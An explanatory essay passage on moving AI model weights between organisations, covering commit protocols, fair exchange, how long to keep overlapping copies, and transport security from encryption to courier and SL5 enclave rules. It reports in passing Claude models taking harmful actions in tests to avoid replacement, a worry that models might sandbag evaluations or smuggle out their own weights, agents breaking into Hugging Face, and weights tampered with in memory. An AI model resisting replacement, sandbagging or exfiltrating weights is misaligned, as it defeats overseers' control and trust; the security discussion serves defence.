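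Their own solution, Paxos Commit, spreads the decision over 2*F* + 1 coordinators and keeps working as long as *F* + 1 of them are running and can communicate. With *F* = 1, any one of the three coordinators may fail. With *F* = 0, there is a single coordinator and the method is ordinary two-phase commit. For a transfer of weights, three organisations could each run a coordinator. None would need to see the weights, because the coordinators only record whether the handover has gone ahead. The drawbacks are more messages and the difficulty of finding three organisations that both parties accept.

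Extra coordinators protect the parties against a coordinator's crash, but they can't help B if B's own connection is down. According to *The Bad News Theorems*, a University of Washington lecture, a communications failure can block a participant under every possible commit protocol, and no protocol can guarantee that a participant recovering from a crash can work out the result without asking anyone. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved a more general limit in 1985. If messages may take any length of time, the machines follow fixed rules and even one machine may fail, no procedure can both keep the participants consistent and guarantee that they finish. Gray and Lamport therefore promise progress only if enough of the network works normally for long enough.

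Blocking ends when the machines and connections recover, provided the disks survive. Many organisations would accept this risk, since a day without a model is far better than losing it. Someone who depends on the model for urgent work might not accept it.

### When the parties don't trust each other

So far, A and B have followed the rules. Gray and Lamport assume that a failed machine stops without doing anything wrong or losing its records. Two companies might not want to make the same assumption about each other. B could receive the weights, start using them and insist that they never arrived. Or A could collect a signed receipt and then send nothing.

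Computer scientists study this as fair exchange, in which two parties want to swap items so that either both get what they want or neither does. One version is certified mail, which Schunter (2000) describes as a fair exchange of data for a receipt. A wants something close to this when it delivers weights. The receipt is A's evidence that it delivered them, and perhaps its basis for claiming payment.

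In 1980 Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed that no fixed procedure lets two parties sign a contract fairly without outside help. The basic reasoning is that neither party has what it needs at the start, and each message gives something new only to its receiver. One party must therefore get everything it needs before the other does, and if it is dishonest, it can stop at that point.

The parties can reduce the advantage by exchanging in small pieces. Some protocols do this with random choices, but they need a great many messages, come only close to fairness and usually assume that the two sides have similar computing power. For weights, A could deliver one file for each instalment of the price, but that would work better for coal, where half the shipment is worth about half the money. A model with a missing file is probably of little use, so B would have paid nearly the full price before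 it had a working model, and A could hold back the last file.

Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved more generally in 1999 that strict fair exchange needs a trusted third party. They adapted a 1985 proof by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which, like the two generals argument, is about reaching agreement when something may fail. When someone on a cryptography mailing list later guessed that a proof about fair exchange would resemble the two generals argument, danimoth (2016) pointed to both proofs in a reply, *Proposal of a fair contract signing protocol*.

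If every message were certain to arrive, the two generals could agree on a time, but a reliable network doesn't solve the problem of dishonesty. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) studied a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time, with participants who may behave maliciously. They proved that fair exchange is still impossible unless there is an identified process that everyone trusts beforehand. Even with trusted processes, they found that a further assumption was necessary. Faster or more reliable lines between A and B therefore cannot replace a party they both trust.

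The simplest use of a third party is to have it collect both items before passing either on. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same time. Both send their digital identity cards to the third party, which forwards the cards once it has both. In a sale of weights, the third party could collect the model from A and the payment or receipt from B.

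For a large, secret model, this means giving the third party terabytes of weights that it has no other reason to hold. That gives thieves one more place to attack, and a crash or dishonesty at the third party could also ruin the transfer.

### Calling the third party only in a dispute

In an optimistic protocol, the parties normally deal with each other directly. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner (1997), in *Optimistic fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, describe one that needs the third party only if somebody cheats or crashes. They designed it for signatures, but say that others can adapt it to encrypted data. A simplified version for weights might go like this:

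1. A sends B the encrypted weights and a locked copy of the key that only the third party can open.
2. B sends A a signed receipt.
3. A sends B the key.

The third party takes no part in the exchange if A and B both follow the steps. If A takes the receipt but withholds the key, B sends the third party the locked key and a copy of the receipt. The third party unlocks the key for B and makes sure A has the receipt. If B never sends a receipt, A can ask the third party to cancel. The third party then refuses to unlock the key and issues a signed cancellation, which makes any receipt for that delivery void. It must act on whichever request arrives first and never reverse that decision, because otherwise A could have a valid cancellation while B had the key.

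Asokan, Shoup and Waidner consider it a central feature of their protocol that either player can force a fair and timely end without the other's cooperation. An honest B wouldn't have to wait indefinitely for a key from a company that had stopped answering. A further benefit for weights is that the third party handles only a key and a few short messages, so it never needs to receive the model.

In practice, B needs to know that the locked key is the right one and that the files contain the promised model, and it can't learn either from the hash of an encrypted file. The third party must also be reachable when a dispute comes up, possibly years after the parties chose it. These protocols are also easy to get wrong. Using an automated tool, researchers found that a dishonest participant in a related contract-signing protocol by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner could produce inconsistent versions of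 a contract. In a similar protocol by another group, a careless or corrupt third party could make the exchange unfair, and the cheated participant could not hold the third party to account.

A move has a more basic problem. B wants to receive the weights and also wants A to have no copy left, but a third party can deliver only the weights. It can collect A's signed statement that the files have been deleted, but A could send the same statement if it had forgotten a backup or lied. B therefore needs other evidence that A has no copy left.

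If the handover fails, A has this problem. Once B has had readable weights, an order to abort requires B to delete them, but A can't see whether it does. Encryption helps as long as B has never had the key. Once B has had it, a third party can settle who gets the money or the receipt, but can't take the model back from A or B.

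## Which is worse, an extra copy or no copy?

For an ordinary commercial model, losing the last copy is probably worse, because similar models are already public and a thief would gain little. An extra copy is worse if the model could help someone kill large numbers of people, because nobody can recall it. The sender should decide how long to keep its copy by weighing these two harms.

### What disappears with the last copy

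A temporary loss of the weights causes an outage, but after a permanent loss somebody has to train the model again. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that the weights are the end product of a developer's whole investment. For a leading model, that investment can be hundreds of millions of dollars and months of work.

Even a developer that still had its data and code would end up with a different model if it retrained. Training usually starts from random numbers and shuffles the data, and thousands of chips working together don't always add numbers in the same order. These small differences grow during training. The new model might do about as well on tests as the old one but still answer many questions differently, so customers would have to recheck products built on the old model, and safety testers would have to start again. In *An update on our model deprecation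 commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic calls each of its models "unique in its character and capabilities".

A receiver that was given only the weights can't retrain the model, so it depends on the sender, which may be closing down. Developers also save snapshots of a model during training, and a late snapshot could replace most of what was lost. But it would be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model, so in a strict move the sender has to delete the snapshots too. Losing the receiver's copy is therefore worse the more thoroughly the sender has deleted its own copies.

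Outsiders can also suffer when they have no model they can run themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models in its investigation, but their guardrails misclassified the work as an attack. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face instead used open-weight models, which anyone can download.

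### What an escaped copy can do

Anyone who holds an unauthorised copy can modify it, run it and pass it on. The developer can't withdraw access or see what people do with it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about models released on purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned the accounts. CBS News explains that Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees, a control it would not have over someone running a stolen copy.

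The model's own refusals offer little protection. Safeguards are relatively easy to remove once the weights are out, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, mentions that safeguards can be bypassed by further training or by prompts designed to get past the refusals.

A state that stole the weights might keep them to itself instead of putting them on the internet. That would limit the number of people who could misuse them but make the theft harder to discover. *AI Security Priorities* warns that such a theft could wipe out years of a country's technological lead.

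The harm from an extra copy depends on what the model can do. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends security levels based on a model's capabilities. A model that could help people build certain weapons of mass destruction gets level 2, although the framework calls a leak potentially "highly damaging". A model that could manipulate people on a large scale also gets level 2, partly because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. A model that could automate AI research gets level 4, on the condition that the whole industry adopts it. The company also considers how much security would hinder innovation, so the levels don't rank capabilities by harm alone.

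The harm from a leak also depends on what people can already download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and other open-weight models did about as well. A thief who took the closed model that month would have gained little in this one area. A leak should do less extra harm as the model ages, unless developers stop releasing open-weight models with the same abilities.

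### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

Retired models are the easiest case for preservation, because a leaked old model usually does less damage than a leaked new one. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The promise covers only the files. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that Anthropic can't afford to keep every old model running for customers, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models.

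Anthropic gave four reasons:

- Safety: in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object.
- Users: some people value a particular model even after a more capable one comes out.
- Research: scientists can learn from comparing old models with new ones.
- Welfare: models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which the company calls its most speculative reason.

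The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this commitment went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but he wanted more done to keep old models accessible. That is a fair complaint, because people can't use a model that is only kept in storage. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and still offers it to paying subscribers, but has not promised to do the same for other models.

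The research reason seems the strongest. The welfare reason is weaker, even for someone who thinks models may have experiences. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on a digital minds blog, compares stored weights to DNA. If scientists kept your DNA and later used it to create happy people with your genes, you would still have died. The essay acknowledges that weights hold far more of a model's psychology than DNA holds of a person's, but argues that even an exact psychological double in another galaxy wouldn't amount to your survival. If the being that matters is one running instance of the model, or one conversation, then keeping one copy of the weights may do nothing for it.

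Still, keeping a file is cheap. In the essay, three chatbots each estimated that storing one copy of a Claude model would cost under $100 a year. Chatbot estimates are poor evidence, but even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. A weak reason is therefore enough to keep the weights of a harmless model.

The promise is hard to reconcile with a strict move. If Anthropic handed a released model to another organisation and deleted its own copy, it would have to argue that the receiver was now preserving the weights on its behalf. The time limit also matters, because a company that is closing down may need to hand its models to someone else. In its later constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour it wants from its models, Anthropic says it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company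 ceases to exist. It doesn't name a successor or a method.

### Models too dangerous to keep

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that the reasons for keeping old weights add up to a considerable case, though he rejects the safety argument. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI, they should never have deployed that AI. His main objection is that a future Claude model might turn out, some time after release, to be extremely dangerous, for instance because it can help build biological weapons. Anthropic would then need to shut it down quickly, and keeping the weights might be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them, or the model itself or a related one could smuggle them out.

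Häggström thinks this is plausible, because tests before release miss things. People have kept discovering new abilities in models months after release, and a capable model might deliberately do badly in a test. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and that if the case is likely enough, it shouldn't have made the promise.

One reader, commenting on a forum post of *On model weight preservation*, suggested that people could store dangerous weights as they store smallpox. They could etch the encrypted weights on quartz glass and bury them offline, so that researchers could still study how the model went wrong. A reader of Häggström's blog suggested keeping the weights at an offline, high-security site and setting a date for permanent deletion.

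Someone, presumably Häggström, replied on the forum that this might make sense in some circumstances. But whoever decides would have to weigh the value of studying the model against the chance that someone steals it, decrypts it and causes a global catastrophe. An earlier promise to keep all weights would distort that decision.

This answer seems right, and the vault also has a practical weakness. It protects the weights only while nobody is using them, and researchers who want to study the model have to take it out, decrypt it and run it. A fixed deletion date would limit how often they did so. But deleting the developer's copy does little good if a cloud company or a thief has another one. In that case the developer would probably want to keep its copy, to work out what the stolen one can do.

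*Model weight preservation* also finds the objection fairly compelling. It considers the counter-argument that an unbreakable promise might help people strike deals with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, but doubts that anyone would believe such a promise. A promise with exceptions for safety would be more credible. Anthropic has since moved some way towards allowing such exceptions. Its constitution for Claude makes an exception for "extreme cases", but the only example Anthropic gives is a legal duty to delete the weights. It is unclear whether a danger the company discovered itself would count.

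### How long should both sides keep the weights?

In a move, the same disagreement becomes a question of days. The longer the sender keeps its copy, the more time the receiver has to find faults in its own and ask for another delivery, but also the more time a thief has. A simple model can balance the two. It uses six quantities:

- *T*: the overlap period, in days, starting when the receiver reports that it has a copy
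- *D*: the harm a leak would do
- λ: the chance per day that the sender's extra copy leaks
- *L*: the cost of losing the last copy
- *q*: the chance that the receiver's copy has a fault that its first checks missed
- μ: the daily rate at which further testing finds such a fault

The expected cost, meaning the average over many such handovers, is:

*D*·λ·*T* + *L*·*q*·exp(−μ*T*)

The first part is the cost of leaks, which grows by the same amount every day. The second is the cost of losing the last copy. exp(−μ*T*) is the share of faults still undiscovered after *T* days, so this cost shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly.

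Waiting slightly longer is worthwhile as long as it reduces the second part by more than it adds to the first. The best overlap, *T*\*, is where the two changes are equal:

- *D*·λ = *L*·*q*·μ·exp(−μ*T*\*)
- exp(μ*T*\*) = *L*·*q*·μ / (*D*·λ)
- *T*\* = ln(*L*·*q*·μ / (*D*·λ)) / μ

If this comes out negative, the best overlap is zero, because waiting costs more than it saves from the start.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose losing the model would cost $1 billion (*L*) and a leak would do $10 billion of harm (*D*). The receiver's copy has a 2% chance of a hidden fault (*q* = 0.02), testing finds faults at a rate of 0.5 a day (μ = 0.5), and the extra copy has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking each day (λ = 0.0001). Then *L*·*q*·μ is $10 million a day and *D*·λ is $1 million a day. Their ratio is 10, the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, and dividing by 0.5 gives about 4.6 days.

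| Overlap | Expected cost of a leak | Expected cost of last-copy loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| 1 day | $1.0 million | $12.1 million | $13.1 million |
| 4.6 days | $4.6 million | $2.0 million | $6.6 million |
| 10 days | $10.0 million | $0.1 million | $10.1 million |
| 30 days | $30.0 million | Almost nothing | $30.0 million |

In this example, a leak does ten times as much harm as a lost model, but the sender should still keep its copy for several days because a hidden fault is much more likely than a leak. Any overlap of three to seven days costs at most about $1 million more than the cheapest option. Keeping the copy for a month is worse than having no overlap.

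If a leak would do $1 trillion of harm, the first day of overlap would add $100 million to the expected cost of a leak and cut the expected cost of having no copy by only about $8 million, so the best overlap is zero. With the other inputs unchanged, the best overlap is zero whenever *D*, the harm from a leak, is $100 billion or more.

The parties can change some of the inputs, which may help more than finding the exact best overlap. If testing took an hour on average to find a fault (μ = 24), the best overlap would be about 94 minutes even for the trillion-dollar model, and the expected cost would fall from $20 million to about $11 million. Storing the sender's copy offline might have a similar effect. If it made a leak a hundred times less likely, the best overlap for this model would be 4.6 days again. The argument for the smallpox vault rests on the same reasoning, and it holds only if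 the vault is that secure.

### Where the calculation can mislead

Nobody knows λ. The public record contains only a few cases of stolen or leaked weights, omits thefts that left no trace, and doesn't show how many copies companies held or for how long. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked five American AI companies for data on all known attempts to gain illegal access to their weights, according to Alexandra Alper of Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Full answers would help, but they would still omit attempts nobody noticed.

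The best overlap depends heavily on the leak rate, λ. In the $10 billion example, a leak rate ten times higher reduces the best overlap from 4.6 days to zero, and one ten times lower raises it to 9.2 days. A security team could easily misjudge λ by a factor of ten, so the parties should test their plan against a range of values and be wary if it makes sense for only one of them.

The formula also assumes that testing will eventually find every fault and that the sender can always deliver again. Both assumptions fail if the two copies share a weakness. The sender's original may be damaged in the same way, or both sides may rely on the same faulty test. If the tests could never find half of the faults, the best overlap in the $10 billion example would fall to 3.2 days, but the expected cost would rise from $6.6 million to about $15 million, and waiting longer wouldn't lower it. An intruder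 might also steal the sender's copy and then wipe it, causing a leak and destroying the backup on the same day.

The most serious problem is that most of the harm from a leak would fall on outsiders. If the trillion-dollar model leaked, the two companies might lose only $1 billion in sales and legal costs. Using that loss as *D*, they would choose an overlap of 9.2 days, which would save them about $19 million but expose outsiders to about $920 million in expected harm. Companies acting only in their own interest would therefore keep extra copies for too long, unless a regulator, an insurer or a court made them count the harm to others.

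Losing the last copy also harms outsiders, such as users who depended on the model and researchers who wanted to study it. Those losses have a rough upper limit because people can usually switch to another model, but the harm a sufficiently dangerous model could do has no such limit. When one possible outcome is a catastrophe that nobody could pay for, the average loss in dollars is a poor guide, and it seems wiser to forbid the overlap, or the handover itself, than to calculate how long the overlap should last.

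## How are weights protected on the way?

The sender can best protect the weights by encrypting them before they leave and holding back the key until they arrive, so that anyone who steals them on the way gets only unreadable data. But encryption can't stop a drive from getting lost, and it no longer helps once somebody has decrypted the files at either end. For the most valuable models, the strictest draft standard would have organisations carry the weights on encrypted drives instead of sending them over a network.

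### Threats and defences

| Threat | What happens | Main defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | An outsider copies the data from a cable or a drive | Encryption, with the key sent separately | The thief keeps the data and waits for the key to leak |
| Substitution | An outsider swaps the files for others or poses as the receiver | Digital signatures, and proof of identity from both sides | The outsider has stolen a signing key |
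| Compromised endpoint | An attacker already controls the sending or receiving machine | Single-purpose machines that prove what software they run | The hardware that supplies the proof has a flaw |
| Dishonest insider | Somebody with legitimate access makes an extra copy | Two people for every sensitive step | The two people work together |
| Loss or damage | A drive disappears or fails, or an error corrupts a file | The sender keeps its copy until the receiver has checked the delivery | The check misses a fault |

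A compromised endpoint is probably the hardest of these threats to counter, because the machines at each end have to handle readable weights. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes tests in which the security firm Eclypsium remotely altered the weights a model was using on an Nvidia platform. The altered model told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack takes less than a minute, but the attacker generally needs access to a network that reaches certain auxiliary processors, and some protections have to be turned off. Nvidia said that the industry already knew about such attacks and that strong memory protections can block them. Eclypsium changed the weights in the machine's memory, so the files on disk could presumably still have passed a hash check.

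Insiders are dangerous because they already have access. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, also counts AI agents as insiders because they act on their own with access that somebody has given them.

Guo and Tomlinson also warn of silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. If such a chip corrupts a file while the sender is packing it, and the sender then computes the hash from the corrupted version, the receiver's hash will match and both sides will believe the file is good. The sender should therefore compute the hash from the original file before packing it.

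RAND's basic controls for weights also include regular backups, as well as hashes and digital signatures, which can reveal a substituted file. RAND lists model theft among the threats that backups reduce. That seems wrong, because a backup helps the owner recover a lost model but is also another copy that a thief could steal.

### Sending weights over a network

An attacker on a link between two data centres may impersonate each side to the other. Guo and Tomlinson mention this, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack. Encryption alone doesn't prevent it, because the sender would be encrypting the weights for the attacker. Mutual authentication requires each side to prove its identity before any data moves. An ordinary website visit has weaker protection, because usually only the website proves its identity.

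The following sequence is an illustration put together from standard parts:

1. Identify: the two security teams exchange the public keys that will prove their identities, in person or over a channel they already trust.
2. Pack: the sender encrypts the files with a new key on a protected machine and signs a list of their hashes.
3. Connect: each side uses a machine reserved for transfers. The machines authenticate each other and set up an encrypted connection.
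4. Send: the sender transmits the files in pieces and repeats any that fail.
5. Unlock: the receiver moves the files to a protected machine and confirms that they are complete. The sender then releases the key.
6. Close: both sides shut the connection and clear the transfer machines.

Encrypting the weight files as well as the connection keeps the files unreadable even if an attacker takes over the transfer machine. The connection's own encryption ends at that machine, which is exposed because it faces the outside network. Guo and Tomlinson call such machines data transfer nodes and consider monitoring and logging essential there. They add that some high-security data centres could limit how fast data passes through their gateways.

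A dedicated link, such as a leased optical fibre, reduces the number of outsiders who can reach the transfer machines. Microsoft already connects some of its own data centres with dedicated fibre to train models across them. But a long cable passes through places that neither organisation guards, so the parties still need encryption. A private line might also cost more than it is worth for a single delivery.

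Someone who records the encrypted traffic can keep it for years and try to decrypt it later. The two sides can make this harder by using temporary connection keys and discarding them afterwards. A future quantum computer might still break older methods of agreeing on those keys. In 2024, NIST published its first standards for methods meant to resist quantum computers, and using them makes sense for any model that would still be dangerous in ten years.

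None of this helps if the receiver's machine is compromised when the key arrives. *AI Security Priorities* recommends checking that a secure device is genuine and correctly configured before putting weights on it. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system that releases the key only to a machine that has passed such a check. However, an attacker who has extracted the machine's signing key could fake the result.

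### Sending weights by courier

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes control MP-5 for moving storage media. It requires an organisation to protect and track media outside its controlled areas, document the transport and let only authorised people take part. An optional addition requires a named custodian throughout the journey. The organisation chooses the specific protections, which can include locked containers and encryption.

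For model weights, those requirements could lead to a procedure like this one, which is again an illustration:

1. Write: two employees copy the encrypted files to the drives, check that the drives can be read, and record the serial numbers.
2. Seal: they put the drives in numbered tamper-evident bags inside a locked case, and send the numbers to the receiver separately.
3. Carry: two couriers stay with the case for the whole journey.
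4. Sign: whenever the case changes hands, both sides sign a receipt with the time, the serial numbers and the condition of the seals.
5. Inspect: the receiver compares the numbers and seals with the sender's list and reads the drives on an isolated machine.
6. Unlock: the sender releases the key through another channel, after it has the final receipt and the receiver has confirmed that the encrypted files are complete.

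The seals may reveal that somebody opened the bag, but they don't keep anyone out, and a skilled attacker can sometimes open and reseal a bag without leaving a trace. With two couriers, a thief has to deceive or bribe both. The receipts narrow down where a missing drive disappeared and help settle disputes over whether it was delivered, but they don't prove what was on it.

The receiver needs the isolated machine because a drive contains a small computer with its own built-in software. Guo and Tomlinson list storage controllers among the components whose software can bypass many ordinary security measures and remain after the operating system is reinstalled. Somebody who swapped the drive could therefore attack the receiver as well as steal the model.

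According to Intelligence Community News, networks with no outside connection already have an intake process for files. Staff scan each file for malware, check its type and origin, and work in pairs where the rules require it. These checks don't identify a program's components, so a file can pass all of them and still contain a component that nobody has examined. Weights pose a similar problem, because a malware scan doesn't show how a model will behave.

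The Los Alamos delivery had some of these features, including locked briefcases and armed security. Guards protect a drive only while they are with it, but encryption still protects the weights if the drive is stolen, so encryption would usually be the better choice if the parties could have only one.

### Does a second drive help?

Sending two drives by separate routes makes it more likely that at least one arrives, but also gives thieves two chances. Suppose each drive has a 2% chance of failing to arrive intact and a 0.5% chance of being stolen or secretly copied, and the key has a 1% chance of leaking. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all the events as independent.

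| Shipment | Whole model arrives | Thief gets a whole model, unencrypted | Thief gets a whole model and its key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drive | 98% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Two drives, each with the whole model | 99.96% | About 1% | About 0.01% |
| Two drives, each with half the model | 96.04% | 0.0025% | 0.000025% |

Without encryption, sending a second drive with a full copy of the weights cuts the chance of a failed delivery from one in 50 to one in 2,500, but doubles the chance of theft. Splitting the weights between the two drives makes theft less likely, because a thief would need both halves, but makes a failed delivery more likely, because the receiver needs both drives to arrive.

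With encryption, the second full drive still doubles the risk of theft, but only from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000. For most models, a much more reliable delivery would be worth that small increase in risk.

The sender can better protect the weights by encrypting each drive with a different key and releasing a key only after its drive arrives. If the first drive goes missing and the second arrives, the sender releases the second drive's key and destroys the first's. Even if the receiver's key leaks years later, a thief who has the missing drive can't use it to decrypt that drive, as they could if both drives had the same key.

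Encryption therefore removes most of the conflict, but if the only key is lost, neither drive is any use. A key is only a few dozen bytes long, so the sender can easily store a spare and send it again, though each spare could also be stolen. The invented figures are too optimistic if the same employee packs the drives and handles the key, because that person could steal both.

A second drive is also less valuable if the sender keeps its original, because losing a drive then only delays the transfer by a few days. Sending two at once is mainly worthwhile when the parties can't accept that delay, or when the sender may not be around to send another.

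### Weight enclaves and the SL5 standard

The most detailed public rules for carrying weights between buildings come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the first draft of these rules, version 0.1, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want AI companies to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, and they assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft adds to SP 800-53 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips.

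Under the draft, a company does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, it keeps the weights in weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines that run only approved software. Several rules affect how weights can travel:

- Each enclave must be in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves, but must not connect them directly by network.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave.
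- Any transfer too large for that limit must travel on encrypted physical media, with suitable physical safeguards.
- Where the company's wider network joins two facilities, traffic must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers.
- Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must have the highest level of internal clearance.

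The two encryption devices protect against a flaw or hidden back door in one supplier's product, following a "Rule of Two" used by the NSA. But a device that fails must block traffic rather than let it through unencrypted, so the link stops if either one fails. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both work only 99.8% of the time, so the link is down about twice as much of the time as with one device. How to provide spares is still an open question in the draft.

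The devices must also meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption equipment. *AI Security Priorities* notes that this standard was not designed explicitly for attacks by states. It reports estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether level 3 is enough or whether companies need NSA-certified equipment, which is available to the government and its contractors.

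### What a slow exit costs

The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that their size already makes them hard to smuggle out. A hardware limit still works if an intruder has taken over the software undetected.

Thiergart and colleagues don't set a figure, because the right limit depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. Purely as an illustration, take 1 megabyte per second and a model the size of Mistral Large 4:

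- 2.1 terabytes = 2,100,000 megabytes
- 2,100,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,100,000 seconds
- 2,100,000 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day = about 24 days

The same files would take 28 minutes to send over the 10-gigabit link in the earlier example. An intruder who could hide the weights in only a tenth of the permitted traffic would need about eight months to steal them.

The delay is shorter if the intruder compresses the model first. A 610-gigabyte version would take about seven days to copy out, and a 298-gigabyte version three and a half. The company should base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing. A limit of about 0.14 megabytes per second would make the 298-gigabyte version take 24 days.

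A low bandwidth limit may be less of a problem for text than it sounds. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabyte per second carries about 250,000 tokens per second, enough to send 5,000 users 50 tokens a second each. A service that produces video would soon run out of capacity. Thiergart and colleagues say that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the output the service needs to send, and that companies need other controls if they aren't. They also suggest ways to send less, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

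But a legitimate transfer of the whole model under the limit would also take 24 days. A courier who delivers the model on a drive in 12 hours averages about 49 megabytes per second, nearly 50 times the limit. The limit therefore gives both the owner and the thief a reason to use physical media.

This also creates a way around the limit, because a drive that holds the whole model can fit in a pocket. An employee who is allowed to make such drives could carry out in one evening a model that would take more than three weeks to send over the network. The rule that two people must authorise the operation matters most here, and the company should record every drive as carefully as it monitors its outgoing traffic.

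### Applying the rules between two organisations

The draft governs one organisation's facilities, so applying it to a handover between two is an inference. If both organisations followed it, they apparently couldn't run a cable between their protected networks, because each network must have no outside connections. The weights would have to travel on physical media even if they were small enough for the limit.

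The companies would also have to decide whose staff hold the drives between the two buildings, and whether each accepts the other's background checks. The draft requires a company to keep data from outside in a separate area until it has been screened. That rule is mainly about training data and prompts, but a receiver would have good reason to treat another company's weights the same way. Screening might not catch a deliberate change, since Thiergart and colleagues consider existing methods inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

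The draft also leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a state, even with several approved encryption devices in a row. If no one can, training one model across distant sites could become impractical, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. One speculative alternative in the draft is to carry the updates between sites on physical media once a day.

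This restriction is much less of a problem for a handover, because the sender needs to deliver the weights only once and a day's delay usually matters little. A courier seems the better choice for weights that a leading intelligence agency is likely to want, at least until somebody shows that long-distance links are safe enough. For an ordinary commercial model, an encrypted network transfer is probably adequate and avoids the risk of losing a drive.

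### Data centres with one-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities designed only for running finished models. They would be divided into isolated parts, with what passes between them controlled by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A diode might use an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so no software fault could reverse the flow.

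RAND believes that organisations could build these facilities today with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response. They would suit few other users, because they have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry.

Staff could bring in the weights on an encrypted drive, or the sender could transmit them through a diode that only lets data in. These are illustrations, not RAND's procedure. The diode would keep the weights from leaving by the same route, but it would also stop the receiver from acknowledging them. The sender would therefore have to transmit everything more than once, or add spare data from which the receiver could repair gaps. Confirmation would have to come another way, such as a signed receipt, and the sender should keep its copy until it arrives.

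The model's answers also have to get out, presumably through a diode that points outwards. A diode controls only the direction of the data, so on its own it would let out weights as well as answers. The division into isolated parts therefore has to keep the weights away from that diode.

Such a facility would be a poor place to keep the only copy of a model, because the precautions against theft would also make it hard to rescue the weights if the building had to close. An operator could prepare an authorised way to export them in an emergency, but would have to protect that route as well.

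### How far official guidance goes

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST SP 800-239, covers only the computing environment of an AI data centre. It leaves the building, the staff and the supply chain to related work, so it omits much of what makes a courier delivery safe. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres still lack established security standards. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the guidance is voluntary for private companies but might later become part of government contracts. The public comment period ended on 25 September 2026.

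A company that wants to start sooner could use RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. RAND expects that companies can introduce these controls within 6 to 12 months. NIST (2026) put this work and the SL5 draft on the agenda of its workshop on AI data-centre security, but that doesn't make either an official standard.

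In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 or working towards SL3, and that some were well below that. This was her own impression, and it is now more than a year old. If it is still roughly right, companies planning a handover would do better to get the basic steps right (separate keys, two-person custody and clean machines at both ends) than to wait for facilities that meet SL5.

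## How does the receiver show that its copy is complete and works?

The receiver has to show that its files match the sender's, that they came from the sender, that it still has them, and that the model works properly on its machines. Evidence for one of these four claims is weak evidence for the others. For example, a model with intact files from the right company can still give bad answers if the receiver has set up its software wrongly. In a move, the sender should see evidence for all four claims before it deletes anything.

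### Do the bits match?

If the sender and the receiver compute the same hash for a file, their copies are almost certainly identical. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash however large the file is.

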